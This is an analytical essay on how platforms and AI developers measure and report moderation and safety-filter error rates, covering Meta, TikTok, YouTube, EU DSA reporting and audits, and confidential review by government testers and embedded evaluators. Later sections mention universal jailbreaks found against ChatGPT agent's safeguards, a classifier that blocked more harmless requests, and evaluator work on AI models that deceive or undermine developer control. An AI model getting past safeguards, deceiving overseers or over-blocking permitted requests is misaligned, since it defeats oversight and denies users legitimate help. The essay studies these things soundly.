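Meta's *Precision* (2025) uses the usual definition, the share of items Meta acted on that broke the rules. Reviewers relabel samples of this content in several languages, and Meta calculates a 95% confidence range. Two people may check an item, with a third to break ties. The tiebreaker gets around the ambiguity that Facebook cited in 2019, but also hides it. In the example of 1,000 removed posts, if a third reviewer upheld half of the disputed removals, precision would be 90%, and readers would not learn that the first two reviewers had disagreed about one post in ten.

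The 2025 figures look better than the 80–90% implied by the December 2024 estimate, though Instagram's "over 87%" might be within that range. Meta has not said that it measured both the same way. The current measure covers most, but not all, enforcement actions.

The cross-policy page of Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* gives precision for all policies combined. Davy's question about nudity remains unanswered, because an overall precision of 91% could mean 98% for some rules and 70% for others. Meta has still not added recall, which the 2019 advisers also requested.

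Meta stated that about one in ten of its removals were mistakes, and that these mistakes made up fewer than one in 1,000 of all items people posted. Nightingale gives counts of more than 36.5 million mistakes on Facebook and 16.2 million on Instagram in one quarter. If users posted 200 billion items, which would fit Meta's "hundreds of billions", the roughly 53 million mistakes would be about 0.03% of them. This share is close to the false-positive rate because almost everything people post is harmless.

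Expecting an AI developer to match Meta's precision would be unfair, because dangerous requests are much rarer than posts that break Meta's rules, and a classifier's precision falls as the content it is meant to detect becomes rarer.

A quarterly worldwide average also leaves a lot out. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), a bug more than doubled the number of false positives for a very brief period in late 2025, although the mistake rate was otherwise steady. Constantin's *Meta’s AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (2026) described people who lost whole accounts by mistake and often could appeal only to another AI system. Because Meta calculates precision from items of content, the figure may not capture such cases, even though losing an account is much worse than losing a post.

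The average may also hide differences between languages. In *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026), employees said that Meta's newer AI systems often misread nuance, particularly in languages other than English. Meta replied that in its latest tests these systems made 13% fewer mistakes than human reviewers and found 10% more violations. These figures cover both kinds of error, but only relative to the human reviewers' results, which Meta did not state. If reviewers were wrong in 9% of removals, for instance, a 13% reduction would lower that to about 7.8%.

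### Sampling what gets through

Prevalence is the closest thing in Meta's report to a measure of misses. Reviewers label a sample of views, so the estimate includes violating content that no system flagged and no user reported. But prevalence alone cannot give recall, the share of violating views that Meta stopped, because nobody can observe the views that removals prevented. Suppose 1,000 of a million views land on violating content, a prevalence of 0.1%. Meta stopped 90% of violating views if its removals prevented another 9,000, but only half if they prevented another 1,000.

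YouTube publishes a similar figure, the violative view rate. It began tracking this rate internally in 2017 and first published it with data for the end of 2020. Reviewers judge a sample of views, excluding spam, and YouTube reports a range for each quarter. Google's *Transparency Report* shows a fall from 0.63–0.72% of views in late 2017 to 0.08–0.09% in late 2024. Google hired the statistician Arnold Barnett to review the method, which he called "thoroughly sensible" in *YouTube's Violative View Rate Methodology* (Barnett, 2021).

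The rate still depends on what the company forbids. Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement visible changes* records that the rate rose slightly when YouTube tightened its rules on online gambling in early 2025. Meta loosened its rules in January 2025, dropping restrictions on subjects such as immigration and gender. Posts that it now permits no longer count towards prevalence, even if many readers still consider them harmful. This may be one reason outside measurements look worse. *Meta's lax community standards have led to increased harassment* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, found four times as many hateful comments on Facebook as in 2025.

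Changes in prevalence can have several causes at once. The figures for violent and graphic content on Facebook roughly tripled in 18 months:

| Quarter | Prevalence | Meta's explanation for the change |
|---|---|---|
| Q4 2024 | 0.06–0.07% | |
| Q1 2025 | about 0.09% | more sharing of such content, and work to reduce mistakes |
| Q3 2025 | 0.19–0.20% | largely reviewer training and new review procedures |
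| Q4 2025 | 0.15–0.16% | adjustments to automated detection |
| Q2 2026 | 0.20–0.21% | real-world events |

Meta also reported an increase in the second quarter of 2025 and attributed it to its changes to reduce mistakes. This is direct evidence of the trade-off between false positives and misses, and it supports Social Media Today's complaint that Meta presented fewer mistakes as a success while exposing people to more harmful content. But readers can't tell how much of the tripling came from missed content, because the reviewers' standards also changed. Meta could have separated the two effects by having reviewers label the same sample under both the old and new procedures.

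Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) credits large language models with reducing the prevalence of nudity on Facebook from 0.10–0.11% to 0.07–0.08% in the first half of 2026. Meta had announced in March that it would also start using AI to measure prevalence. If similar models both remove content and label the sample used to estimate prevalence, the estimate will leave out violations that neither recognises. Human reviewers would have to check part of the sample to measure how often this happens.

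An AI developer copying the method would need a much larger sample, so it would be tempted to use AI labels too. With simple random sampling, estimating a prevalence of 0.1% to within 0.01 percentage points takes about 380,000 views. If one AI answer in 10,000 were harmful, the same relative accuracy would take about 3.8 million answers. Sampling more heavily where harm is likely, and weighting the results to correct for it, would reduce that number, but the developer would still need to sample some of the traffic that looks harmless.

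## The EU Digital Services Act: error rates required by law

Meta chose which figures to put in its enforcement reports. In the European Union, the Digital Services Act (DSA), a law on how online services deal with illegal or forbidden content, limits that choice by requiring services to report how accurate their automated moderation is. Companies can still decide how to calculate their error rates. The largest platforms published their first reports in a common format in early 2026.

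### The duty and TikTok's first two answers

Article 15(1)(e) requires services to report any automated moderation they use and, for each system, give "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error". Small companies are exempt, and most others report once a year. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU report every six months. Under Article 42, they must also give separate accuracy figures for each of the EU's 24 official languages.

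The word "indicators" gave companies a lot of freedom. In TikTok's *DSA Transparency Report September 2023* (2023), the error rate was the share of appealed automated removals of videos and ads that TikTok reversed, about 6%. In TikTok's *DSA Transparency Report October to December 2023*, it was the share of automated decisions that TikTok had overturned, 1.4%, out of a total that apparently included decisions nobody had appealed. The later rate also covered more kinds of automated action, so the drop is not evidence that TikTok's systems had improved.

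The choice of denominator alone can produce a change of this size. Suppose a platform automatically removes 1,000,000 items, users appeal 100,000 of the removals, and the platform restores 6,000 items. Its error rate is 6% if it divides by appealed removals and 0.6% if it divides by all removals. Both figures leave out wrongful removals that users didn't contest.

### What the common template fixes

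The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) introduced a template that services must fill in and publish as a machine-readable file. Companies had to start collecting data for it on July 1, 2025, according to the European Commission's *Implementing Regulation laying down templates concerning the transparency reporting obligations*. The template is much more specific than Article 15, but it leaves the most important choices to the companies.

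| Subject | What the template fixes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Measures | accuracy, precision and recall | the formulas |
| Coverage | "automatically removed content", with separate rows for each type of system | whether recall includes violations that nobody found |
| Sample | a written description of the method | its size, how the company selects it and who labels it |
| Misses | recall | the miss rate, which is only an optional example |
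| Exposure | a measure such as the share of views that land on forbidden content | how to calculate it |

The phrase "automatically removed content" is too narrow for measuring recall or accuracy. A company can calculate precision from a sample of removed items, but recall also depends on the violations its systems left up. If the company looked only at removed items, recall would always be 100%, because the systems caught every violation in that set, and accuracy, the share of all decisions that were right, would equal precision. The company therefore has to include other content, and the template does not specify which.

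Companies must explain their method in a text field of at most 5,000 characters. The European Commission also asks them to describe, where possible, how error rates differ between groups, and lets them add information on their human reviewers' accuracy. The regulation sets no minimum sample size and requires no margin of error.

### Eight platforms, several denominators

*Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, May 2026) compares the first harmonised reports, covering July to December 2025, from the EU's eight largest social media platforms. It collects the accuracy, precision and recall that each company reported for its own systems.

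These three figures are enough to work out roughly what kind of content each company tested its systems on. With *A* for accuracy, *p* for precision, *r* for recall and *b* for the share of violating items in the sample, the share of wrong decisions is

1 − *A* = *b* × [(1 − *r*) + *r*(1 − *p*)/*p*]

The first term in the brackets counts misses and the second counts false alarms. Solving for *b* gives the last column of the table, assuming a company calculated all three figures from the same items.

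| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Implied share of violating items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% | at most about 1% |
| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% | at most about 2% |
| LinkedIn | 99% | 98% | 87% | about 7% |
| Pinterest | 92% | 96% | 93% | about 74% |
| Snapchat | 84% | 94% | 95% | impossible (over 100%) |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% | about 96% |
| X | 98.8% | 99.8% | 98.7% | about 75% |
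| YouTube, user content | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% | about 1% |
| YouTube, ads | 97.7% | 96.3% | 99.96% | about 59% |

Facebook's figures fit a sample in which nearly everything is harmless, as on the platform itself. TikTok's fit a sample in which nearly everything breaks the rules, which suggests that TikTok counted little beyond the content it eventually removed. Although both companies filled in the same field in the template, Facebook's recall of 52% and TikTok's 93.8% probably measure different things, so comparing them does not show that TikTok's systems miss far less.

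Snapchat reported 94% precision, 95% recall and 84% accuracy, which cannot all describe the same set of items. With that precision and recall, accuracy would be at least about 88%, even allowing for rounding. Snapchat may have averaged the results of several systems or used different samples for different measures. Either would be reasonable as long as readers knew about it.

YouTube's recall for user content is close to zero. In a sample of a million items with these rates, about 10,800 would break the rules. The automated systems would correctly remove about 16 of them and wrongly remove two or three harmless items. Recall may be this low because YouTube counts only items that its systems removed without a human decision. In that case, the 0.15% recall reflects how rarely YouTube lets software decide alone, and most of the apparent misses went to human reviewers, who may have removed them.

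A system that removed nothing would match YouTube's accuracy of 98.9%, because about 98.9% of the items in the sample were harmless. Accuracy is therefore a nearly worthless measure when violations are rare.

Meta also reports higher precision for Facebook and Instagram in the EU than worldwide. Its EU reports for the second half of 2025 give 96% for Facebook and 97% for Instagram, while its worldwide figures for the third quarter are over 90% and over 87%. Both sets could be correct, because the EU figures cover automated removals and the worldwide figures cover most of Meta's enforcement. But a user who wants to know how often Facebook removes posts by mistake could find either 4% or nearly 10%, depending on the report.

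Companies did worst at following the requirement to break figures down by language. Facebook and Instagram covered all 24 languages, and X covered seven. TikTok, YouTube and Snapchat reported by country instead, and Pinterest gave no breakdown at all. Trujillo and colleagues describe LinkedIn's figures as covering 22 languages in one passage and as going by country in another. Snapchat said it used countries because it does not generally track the language of content. Country is a poor substitute for language in a place like Belgium, where an average over users of Dutch, French and German could hide a system that works badly in one of those languages.

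### How many mistakes 97.6% precision allows

TikTok removed about 112 million items in the EU between July and December 2025, according to Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok EU users reach 178 million*. Automated systems handled 93.8% of the violating content without prior human review, and 97.6% of those decisions later proved accurate. This matches the precision in the comparison by Trujillo and colleagues. If the percentages apply to the whole total, the number of mistaken removals is

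112 million × 0.938 × 0.024 ≈ 2.5 million

That is nearly 14,000 a day over six months, or about one for every 70 of TikTok's 178 million monthly users in the EU. Even with high precision, a platform can wrongly remove videos or comments posted by millions of people.

The 2.5 million figure could be too low. If TikTok still counts every decision it has not overturned as accurate, as it seems to have done at the end of 2023, the figure leaves out mistakes that nobody contested. If half of all mistaken removals went uncontested, the real number would be about 5 million. If TikTok instead had reviewers check a random sample of removals, 2.5 million would be a fair estimate.

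The total number of mistakes also depends on which decisions are counted. TikTok reported about 259 million actions taken on its own initiative under its terms, more than twice the number of removals. The rest presumably include milder measures, such as restricting who can see a video. If the same automation and error rates applied to all 259 million actions, there would be about 5.8 million mistakes. Calculating the chance that TikTok will remove a harmless post from any of these totals would also require the number of harmless posts.

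TikTok's reported recall of 93.8% is identical to the share of violating content that its automated systems handled. If TikTok used that share as its recall, the figure leaves out every violation that stayed online. Suppose all removals by human moderators were correct and another 28 million violating items were never found. The automated systems would then have caught about 102.5 million of 137.5 million violations, a recall of about 75%.

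A recall calculated this way would also rise if TikTok employed fewer moderators, because people would make a smaller share of the removals. In the first half of 2026, automated systems made 94.1% of about 104 million removals (Drecksler, 2026, *TikTok reports 189 million monthly users in the EU*). TikTok had 3,738 moderators for the EU, down from 6,354 in October 2024. The small increase in the automated share is therefore not evidence that TikTok found more of the violating content.

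### What appeals add

EU users can appeal a moderation decision to the platform and then to an independent dispute body. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that platforms reversed 30% of the 165 million decisions that users appealed internally, or almost 50 million. The 30% is not an error rate, because people whose content was wrongly removed may be more or less likely to appeal than others. But the reversals are strong evidence that platforms make a large number of wrong moderation decisions. The Commission did not compare the reversals with the total number of decisions, so readers cannot calculate even a minimum error rate from them.

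Independent bodies disagreed with platforms more often, overturning their decisions in 52% of the closed cases about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok in the first half of 2025. One of these bodies, Appeals Centre Europe, published detailed results for April 2025 to March 2026. It checks whether a decision followed the platform's own rules, but the platform does not have to accept its findings.

| What the user disputed | Cases in which the Centre saw the content | Overturned |
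|---|---|---|
| The platform left up harmful content | more than 2,100 | 63% |
| The platform removed the user's content | nearly 600 | 52% |
| The platform suspended the user's account | fewer than 150 | 35% |

The Centre decided another 7,378 cases, 72% of its 10,285 decisions, for the user by default because the platforms did not send it the disputed content. The platforms' error rate across all the decisions could therefore be anywhere from 17%, if they were right in every default case, to 88%, if they were wrong in every one. The published 59% covers only the cases the Centre could review, so it may be far from the true rate for all disputes.

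Most of the missing cases concern suspended accounts. The Centre asks platforms for the last post that led to a suspension, but some say they cannot find it, and others send only the user's profile text. Meta supplied the content in fewer than 100 of more than 4,600 eligible disputes about Facebook and Instagram accounts. The 35% figure for suspensions would be too low if platforms mostly sent the cases they expected to win.

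Disputes about content that stayed up give outsiders some evidence of what filters miss. Even when a platform does not cooperate, the Centre can open the link that the user supplied and judge the post. The Slovak organisation digiQ submitted posts attacking Roma, migrants and other groups, and the Centre overturned the platform's decision in 84% of the cases it reviewed. Most of the posts were in Slovak, and either automated filters had missed them or the platforms had never assessed them. This supports the EU's demand for figures by language, because a filter's overall recall would hardly change if it failed in Slovak.

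The 84% isn't a miss rate, because digiQ selected posts that it believed broke the rules and that the platforms had already decided to leave up. The cases show that platforms miss hate speech in Slovak, but not how often.

### Comparing the reports with the public database

Platforms must also file a "statement of reasons" in a public EU database for each decision to restrict content. A statement describes the decision, including its grounds and whether software made it, but does not include the content. The eight platforms filed about 630 million statements for the second half of 2025. Their own reports should show roughly the same number of decisions, but many do not. Trujillo and colleagues compared the actions that platforms took on their own initiative to enforce their terms:

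| Platform | In its transparency report | In the public database |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 171.8 million | 183.9 million |
| TikTok | 258.7 million | 169.2 million |
| YouTube, user content | 30.0 million | 0.17 million |
| X | 20.9 million | none |
| LinkedIn | 4.0 million | 0.15 million |

These gaps matter because calculating the number of mistakes from a precision figure requires knowing how many decisions it covers. The data on automation has similar gaps. Facebook and Instagram reported extensive automated moderation but marked no decisions in the database as fully automated. X reported making nearly all of its decisions without automation and most of them on the day the content appeared, a combination that Trujillo and colleagues consider implausible.

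In *Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation*, Tessa, Amram and colleagues (2025) reviewed similar mismatches found in earlier studies and proposed that researchers routinely check companies' reports against the database. They acknowledge that this tests only whether a company's statements agree with one another, because the company supplies both the reports and the database entries. To find out whether the statements are true, someone has to compare them with the platform's content.

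*From Reports to Reality* (Sekwenz, Wagner and de Bruijn, 2025) checked whether the totals in Instagram's first four reports equalled the sum of their categories. In the first report, 71.4 million of 76.3 million removals belonged to no listed category. The second report added a spam category with 29.6 million removals, so much of the earlier gap was probably spam. By the fourth report, before the template took effect, the gap had fallen below 150,000.

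### Is the duty "essentially meaningless"?

Davy's essay on missing metrics, which does not discuss the harmonised figures, called the information that platforms had so far published under Article 15(1)(e) "essentially meaningless". Davy attributes the wider weakness of the Act's reporting rules to how the EU chose its metrics. In 2020, the Commission asked companies which figures they already published voluntarily, and the final list of required metrics closely resembled their answers. Davy also objects that the metrics are set out in the Act itself, which is slow to change, and that the later template did not address their definitions.

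Davy is right about the formulas, but the template requires precision, recall and a measure of exposure, none of which Article 15 names. The Commission could therefore demand better figures without amending the Act, though they are still a poor basis for comparing platforms.

The European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026) argues that common categories let researchers, journalists and citizens identify trends and compare platforms, for instance on how many decisions each takes about fraud or the protection of minors. The Commission also expects the shared format to allow large-scale checks against the database and simplify reporting for companies. *Answer given by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on behalf of the European Commission* adds that platforms may automate moderation but must be open about its use and accuracy.

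The study by Trujillo and colleagues supports part of this case. They found the gaps between the reports and the database within about three months of publication, and the common format made it much easier to check the platforms with software. Meta's own enforcement reports have never included a figure like Facebook's recall of 52%, although outside advisers asked for one in 2019. The figure may not mean what it seems to, but researchers can now ask Meta to explain a specific number, whereas before the mandate they could only ask it to publish one.

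The duty has also produced a regular series of reports. The European Commission's *How the Digital Services Act enhances transparency online* lists new reports from most of the largest platforms for August 2026. If a company keeps its method the same, readers can follow its error rates over time even when they can't compare them with another company's. The template requires companies to explain any major change in how they calculate the numbers. Companies must also keep old and corrected versions public for five years, which would make a quiet change of definition like TikTok's in 2023 easier to spot.

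### Which lessons apply to AI filters

The EU's experience suggests that a law requiring AI developers to report error rates should specify the denominator. Accuracy, the share of all requests classified correctly, would be a particularly bad measure. If 100 of a million requests are harmful, a filter that blocks 0.5% of the harmless ones and misses five of the harmful ones is 99.5% accurate. Switching the filter off would raise accuracy to 99.99%.

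Precision is less suitable for AI filters than for social media, because harmful requests are so rare. The law should instead require developers to report the share of harmless requests their filters block, and to state whether they count messages, sessions or accounts. Otherwise developers could choose the unit that makes their filters look best, much as TikTok could choose between appealed removals and all removals.

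Developers should also have to report false positives and misses for the same version and threshold of a filter. Facebook's 96% precision would look reassuring if published without its 52% recall, and TikTok's recall would look better than Facebook's to a reader who did not know how each company calculated it. Developers should describe how they chose the test material, how many items it contained, who labelled them and how often the labellers disagreed. A regulator could run simple automated checks before publication, as Trujillo and colleagues propose for the DSA. Such checks would have caught Snapchat's impossible combination and YouTube's figure of 47 million monthly users in the Netherlands, which has about 18 million residents.

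Platforms, like AI developers, also measure their errors against rules they wrote themselves. In the first half of 2025, 99% of platforms' moderation decisions enforced their own terms rather than the law. A platform or developer can therefore change its error rates by rewriting a rule, and should report such changes alongside the rates.

Outsiders can study a filter's misses more easily on online platforms than in AI chats. A hateful post that a platform's filter misses stays online, where a group like digiQ can find it and show it to an independent body. Wrongly removed posts are harder for outsiders to study, because they are no longer visible and the platform may not hand them over. With AI filters, outsiders can count wrongful blocks, but they can't search private chats for harmful answers, and attackers have no reason to report the ones they get.

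A developer could look for misses by sampling unflagged chats, but people or software would have to read them, and most would come from ordinary users with no connection to weapons or hacking. Misuse is so rare that the sample might contain none. A law could reasonably require developers to report recall on a test set instead, preferably one they did not write.

The EU's breakdown by language would only partly suit AI filters. Publishing how often a filter blocks harmless requests in Slovak or Maltese would be useful, but publishing miss rates by language would help attackers more than publishing an overall miss rate.

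Appeals, on the other hand, could work better for AI users than for people with suspended accounts. If a filter blocks a user's question, the user still has it and can give it to an independent reviewer. The reviewer could judge whether the question was harmless without waiting for the developer to send anything. But only the developer would know what else the filter had read, such as the names of connected tools.

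## Showing the numbers to auditors and governments instead

A developer that wants to keep its miss rates from attackers can still show them to a government agency or an outside evaluator that agrees to confidentiality. With the developer's permission, such a reviewer, unlike an ordinary customer, can send thousands of harmful requests without losing its account, read the classifier's labels, find out whether the developer intended a particular block, and examine a sample of real traffic. So far, confidential reviews have led to repairs but few published figures.

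### What government testers found

Before the launch of ChatGPT agent, OpenAI gave the UK AI Security Institute non-public access to the text of its policies and the reasoning monitor's chains of thought. OpenAI acknowledges that this made weaknesses easier for the institute to find than for a malicious user. The institute started with an older model, o3, and an earlier set of safeguards. Over four rounds of testing, during which OpenAI patched the system, the institute found seven universal attacks that also worked on early versions of ChatGPT agent, and OpenAI then patched them all.

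The review clearly improved the safeguards, and a recall figure on a fixed test set would not have uncovered those techniques. But the public learned only the number of attacks and rounds, and that OpenAI had made repairs. The system card doesn't give the hours of work behind each attack or the number of failed attempts. OpenAI published the card before the institute had tested the repaired system. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also had early access, but the card includes no findings from CAISI.

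A reader can't tell whether the seven attacks were most of the weaknesses or a small part of them. Someone who can see several teams' confidential findings could estimate this with a method that ecologists use to count animals. If one team finds *n*₁ attacks on a system, a second team finds *n*₂, and *k* attacks are on both lists, the total number is roughly

*N* ≈ *n*₁ × *n*₂ / *k*

Suppose a second team had found six attacks on the same version. If three of them matched the institute's, the estimated total would be 14. If only one matched, it would be 42. The method assumes that the teams work independently and that all attacks are equally easy to find. In practice, both teams will find the easy ones first, which makes the estimate too low. Even so, readers would learn more from the estimate than from the number seven, and publishing it would not reveal a technique.

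The public learned even less from CAISI's tests of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Anthropic reported that the agency's researchers had tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". Anthropic gave no number, and the phrase comes from its own account, not from a report by the agency. The government had restricted Fable 5 while the old safeguards were in use, and Anthropic had retrained the cybersecurity classifier in response, but a phrase that describes both versions doesn't show how much the new one improved. CAISI could have published the share of its attacks that each version stopped without describing the attacks. The phrase also gives programmers no information about harmless requests, which the new classifier blocked more often.

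Anthropic promised in the same post to notify officials quickly of significant jailbreaks and to share the safeguards it builds in response, so that officials can test them. It did not promise to publish what the officials find.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In October 2026, Anthropic brought a team of evaluators from METR into its offices with what *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) calls "employee-like access." Anthropic says it cannot publish everything relevant to safety because some of it could help malicious actors and some, such as information about computing and training, is commercially sensitive. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the six evaluators have company equipment and workspace, and Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive findings. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants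 s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions.

A developer's right to redact can cover a great deal. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI speeds up the company's research. METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR had the right to disclose the extent of these redactions, so readers at least know how much they are missing. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential details that might help rival developers move faster. That reason is commercial, or at most a worry about the pace of the whole industry, and is unrelated to people trying to get past a filter. It would hardly justify withholding an error rate, which reveals little about how to train a model.

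Other reviews have needed fewer redactions. METR ran a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and stated in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* that, apart from the redactions noted in the report, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) also compared a public report with its private version. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic had told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

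The same thing could easily happen with a filter. A developer whose best estimate of its filter's miss rate is 4.9%, with an upper bound of 6%, could tell the public the rate is below 5%. Outsiders couldn't tell that the true rate might be higher, but a reviewer who had seen the private estimate could point it out.

OpenAI followed in November with agreements that it describes in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It chose METR and three other organisations: Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers; Transluce, a nonprofit research lab; and Goodfire, which analyses what happens inside models.

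| Evaluator | Subject | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR, at Anthropic | risk assessments, including how far AI speeds up research | METR publishes its results; Anthropic can require redactions |
| METR, at OpenAI | misbehaviour during a large training run, and probably a further test of monitors | METR publishes; OpenAI can redact confidential information |
| Apollo Research, at OpenAI | whether models try to undermine their developers' control | two reports; OpenAI can request redactions, but not because a finding is unfavourable |
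| Transluce, at OpenAI | how well OpenAI's tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating | one report; nothing on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire, at OpenAI | training runs, by analysing the model's internal activity | mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some public findings |

None of these plans mentions measuring how often a filter blocks customers' harmless requests or misses harmful ones. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's statement that the first assessments focus on alignment and safeguards "for models during training and internal use". METR's further test of monitors comes closest, since it should show how much bad behaviour they catch, but those monitors appear to watch for misbehaving AI models, not for users with dangerous requests. Anthropic's agreement with METR is broader, so METR could in principle examine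 the Fable classifiers. SecureBio, which has measured both kinds of error in its own tests, is also an evaluator for Anthropic. However, Anthropic gives its other evaluators less access than METR and more limited rights to publish.

Critics argue that OpenAI has given its evaluators too little access. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee-like access" in September. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, said in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four organisations seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Transluce, one of the evaluators, writes in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI told NPR in reply that no standards for such assessments exist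 yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

To check an error rate, an evaluator mainly needs the test items, labels, thresholds and logs of blocked requests. Talking to staff would still help, because an employee might mention a test whose results the company never published. Under its agreement with OpenAI, Apollo Research could publish such a tip only if OpenAI formally confirmed it or Apollo could establish it independently. If OpenAI declined to confirm it, Apollo could say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain such limits publicly an essential part of the agreement.

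OpenAI also wants time to fix what evaluators find before they publish it, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). A delay makes sense for a jailbreak that still works. Transluce's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* offers a way to decide when a delay is justified. Transluce tells the developer first about a security vulnerability, which it defines as a reproducible flaw that attackers could soon use to cause harm and that has a feasible technical fix. Universal jailbreaks can qualify, but an average miss rate would not seem to, since nobody can get past a filter with that number alone.

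### Audits under the Digital Services Act

Large social media platforms are subject to an older and stricter form of confidential review. Article 37 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms and search engines to pay for an independent audit every year. They must give auditors access to all relevant data and premises, and later publish the audit report, though they may remove confidential information from it. The auditor's fee can't depend on the result. The auditor also can't provide related consulting to the company in the 12 months before or after the audit, or audit the same company for more than ten years in a row.

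The auditor gives an opinion of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative" for each obligation. KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) compares the results for 21 platforms and two search engines. On Article 15(1), which includes the duty to report the accuracy and error rate of automated moderation, 43% of opinions were positive, 30% were positive with comments and 22% were negative.

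Auditors found that some transparency reports had no accuracy or error-rate figures. KPMG lists this among the reasons for opinions of "positive with comments", so a platform could apparently omit a legally required error rate and still pass. The negative opinions came from other gaps, such as missing categories of restrictions. On Article 42(2), three opinions were negative and seven were positive with comments. Auditors noted that some services had not broken down their accuracy figures by language.

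The auditors also found mismatches between platforms' internal data and their published reports. Researchers can't find these mismatches from public data. The audits may have encouraged platforms to improve, since the share of negative audit opinions fell in a year from 31% to 22% on Article 15(1) and from 31% to 14% on Article 42(2).

Most of these findings concern missing or inconsistent figures. KPMG's survey mentions no auditor who relabelled a sample of removed posts to check a platform's stated precision. The audits cover a period before platforms had to use the EU's common template, so they do not explain oddities in newer figures, such as Snapchat's impossible combination of accuracy, precision and recall.

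Readers learn very little from the overall opinions. Auditors gave 19 of the 23 services a negative overall opinion, although 79% of the opinions on individual obligations were positive. X failed no obligations but received a negative overall opinion because of the number of open investigations by the European Commission. For the same reason, the auditors gave no overall opinion for Facebook and Instagram. The share of negative opinions on obligations also depends on how they are counted. Wikipedia had no negative opinions in the first year and the highest share of any service in the second. Its auditor gave one opinion per article of the law, and KPMG counted that opinion for every obligation in the article, so a single problem could count several times.

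### What AI laws require

None of the main AI laws and frameworks in California, New York, the EU and the United States requires developers to report a filter's false-positive rate or miss rate, publicly or in confidence. They require or encourage developers to provide more general information about safeguards.

| Rule | Reporting on how well safeguards work | Recipient | What developers may withhold |
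|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | summaries of assessments of catastrophic risk and their results | the public; a state agency for risks from internal use | trade secrets and details that could harm cybersecurity, public safety or national security |
| New York's RAISE Act | close to California's | the public and a state office | similar to California's |
| EU code of practice | a description of the safeguards, their limits and how they meet the code's standard | the EU's AI Office; a summary for the public where necessary | from the public summary, details that would weaken safeguards or reveal sensitive business information |
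| US framework of June 2026 | no duty; officials can test models before release | federal agencies | no published rule |

SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework that explains, among other things, how they use outside parties to assess whether their safeguards work. With each new model, they must summarise their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and how far outside evaluators were involved. A developer could comply by writing that its biology classifiers performed well in testing, without giving their error rates. If it redacts a published document, it must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as security allows, and keep the full version for five years.

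SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how a developer manages it, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. California doesn't require developers to publish the recall of a bioweapons classifier, for example, but it could penalise a developer for publishing a false or misleading figure.

The governor of New York signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, after agreeing with the legislature to bring it close to California's law. It is due to take effect in January 2027. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California. These reports can reveal that a filter failed in a serious case, but not how often it fails.

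The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models comes closest to requiring evidence about misses. It is voluntary, but developers can follow it to show they meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. Those that sign its safety and security chapter promise safeguards that can withstand attacks such as jailbreaks. They also send the AI Office a report on each of their most capable models, with its risk assessment results. A developer might include recall in that report, and officials could ask for it, but the code does not specify a measure, test set or threshold.

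In the United States, an executive order of June 2, 2026 called for a voluntary framework under which the government can examine leading models up to 30 days before release. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, an October 2026 analysis in Lawfare, argues that the framework works like a licensing system in practice, although the order says it creates no licensing requirement. Developers may therefore find it hard to refuse if officials ask for error rates. The public can't find out whether officials make such requests. The Information reported in November, in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, that the administration would not disclose how the framework works.

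All four address severe harm, so they give officials a reason to ask about the harmful requests a filter misses but little reason to ask about the harmless ones it blocks. A filter that blocked every question about biology would raise no problem under SB 53.

### Publishing a checked range or a pass

Developers could combine confidential review with limited publication. An auditor would see the raw data, test the filter and publish either a range for its miss rate, such as 1–5%, or confirmation that the filter had met a stated limit. Attackers would not see the test items or the topics where the filter is weakest, and readers would not have to rely on the developer's word.

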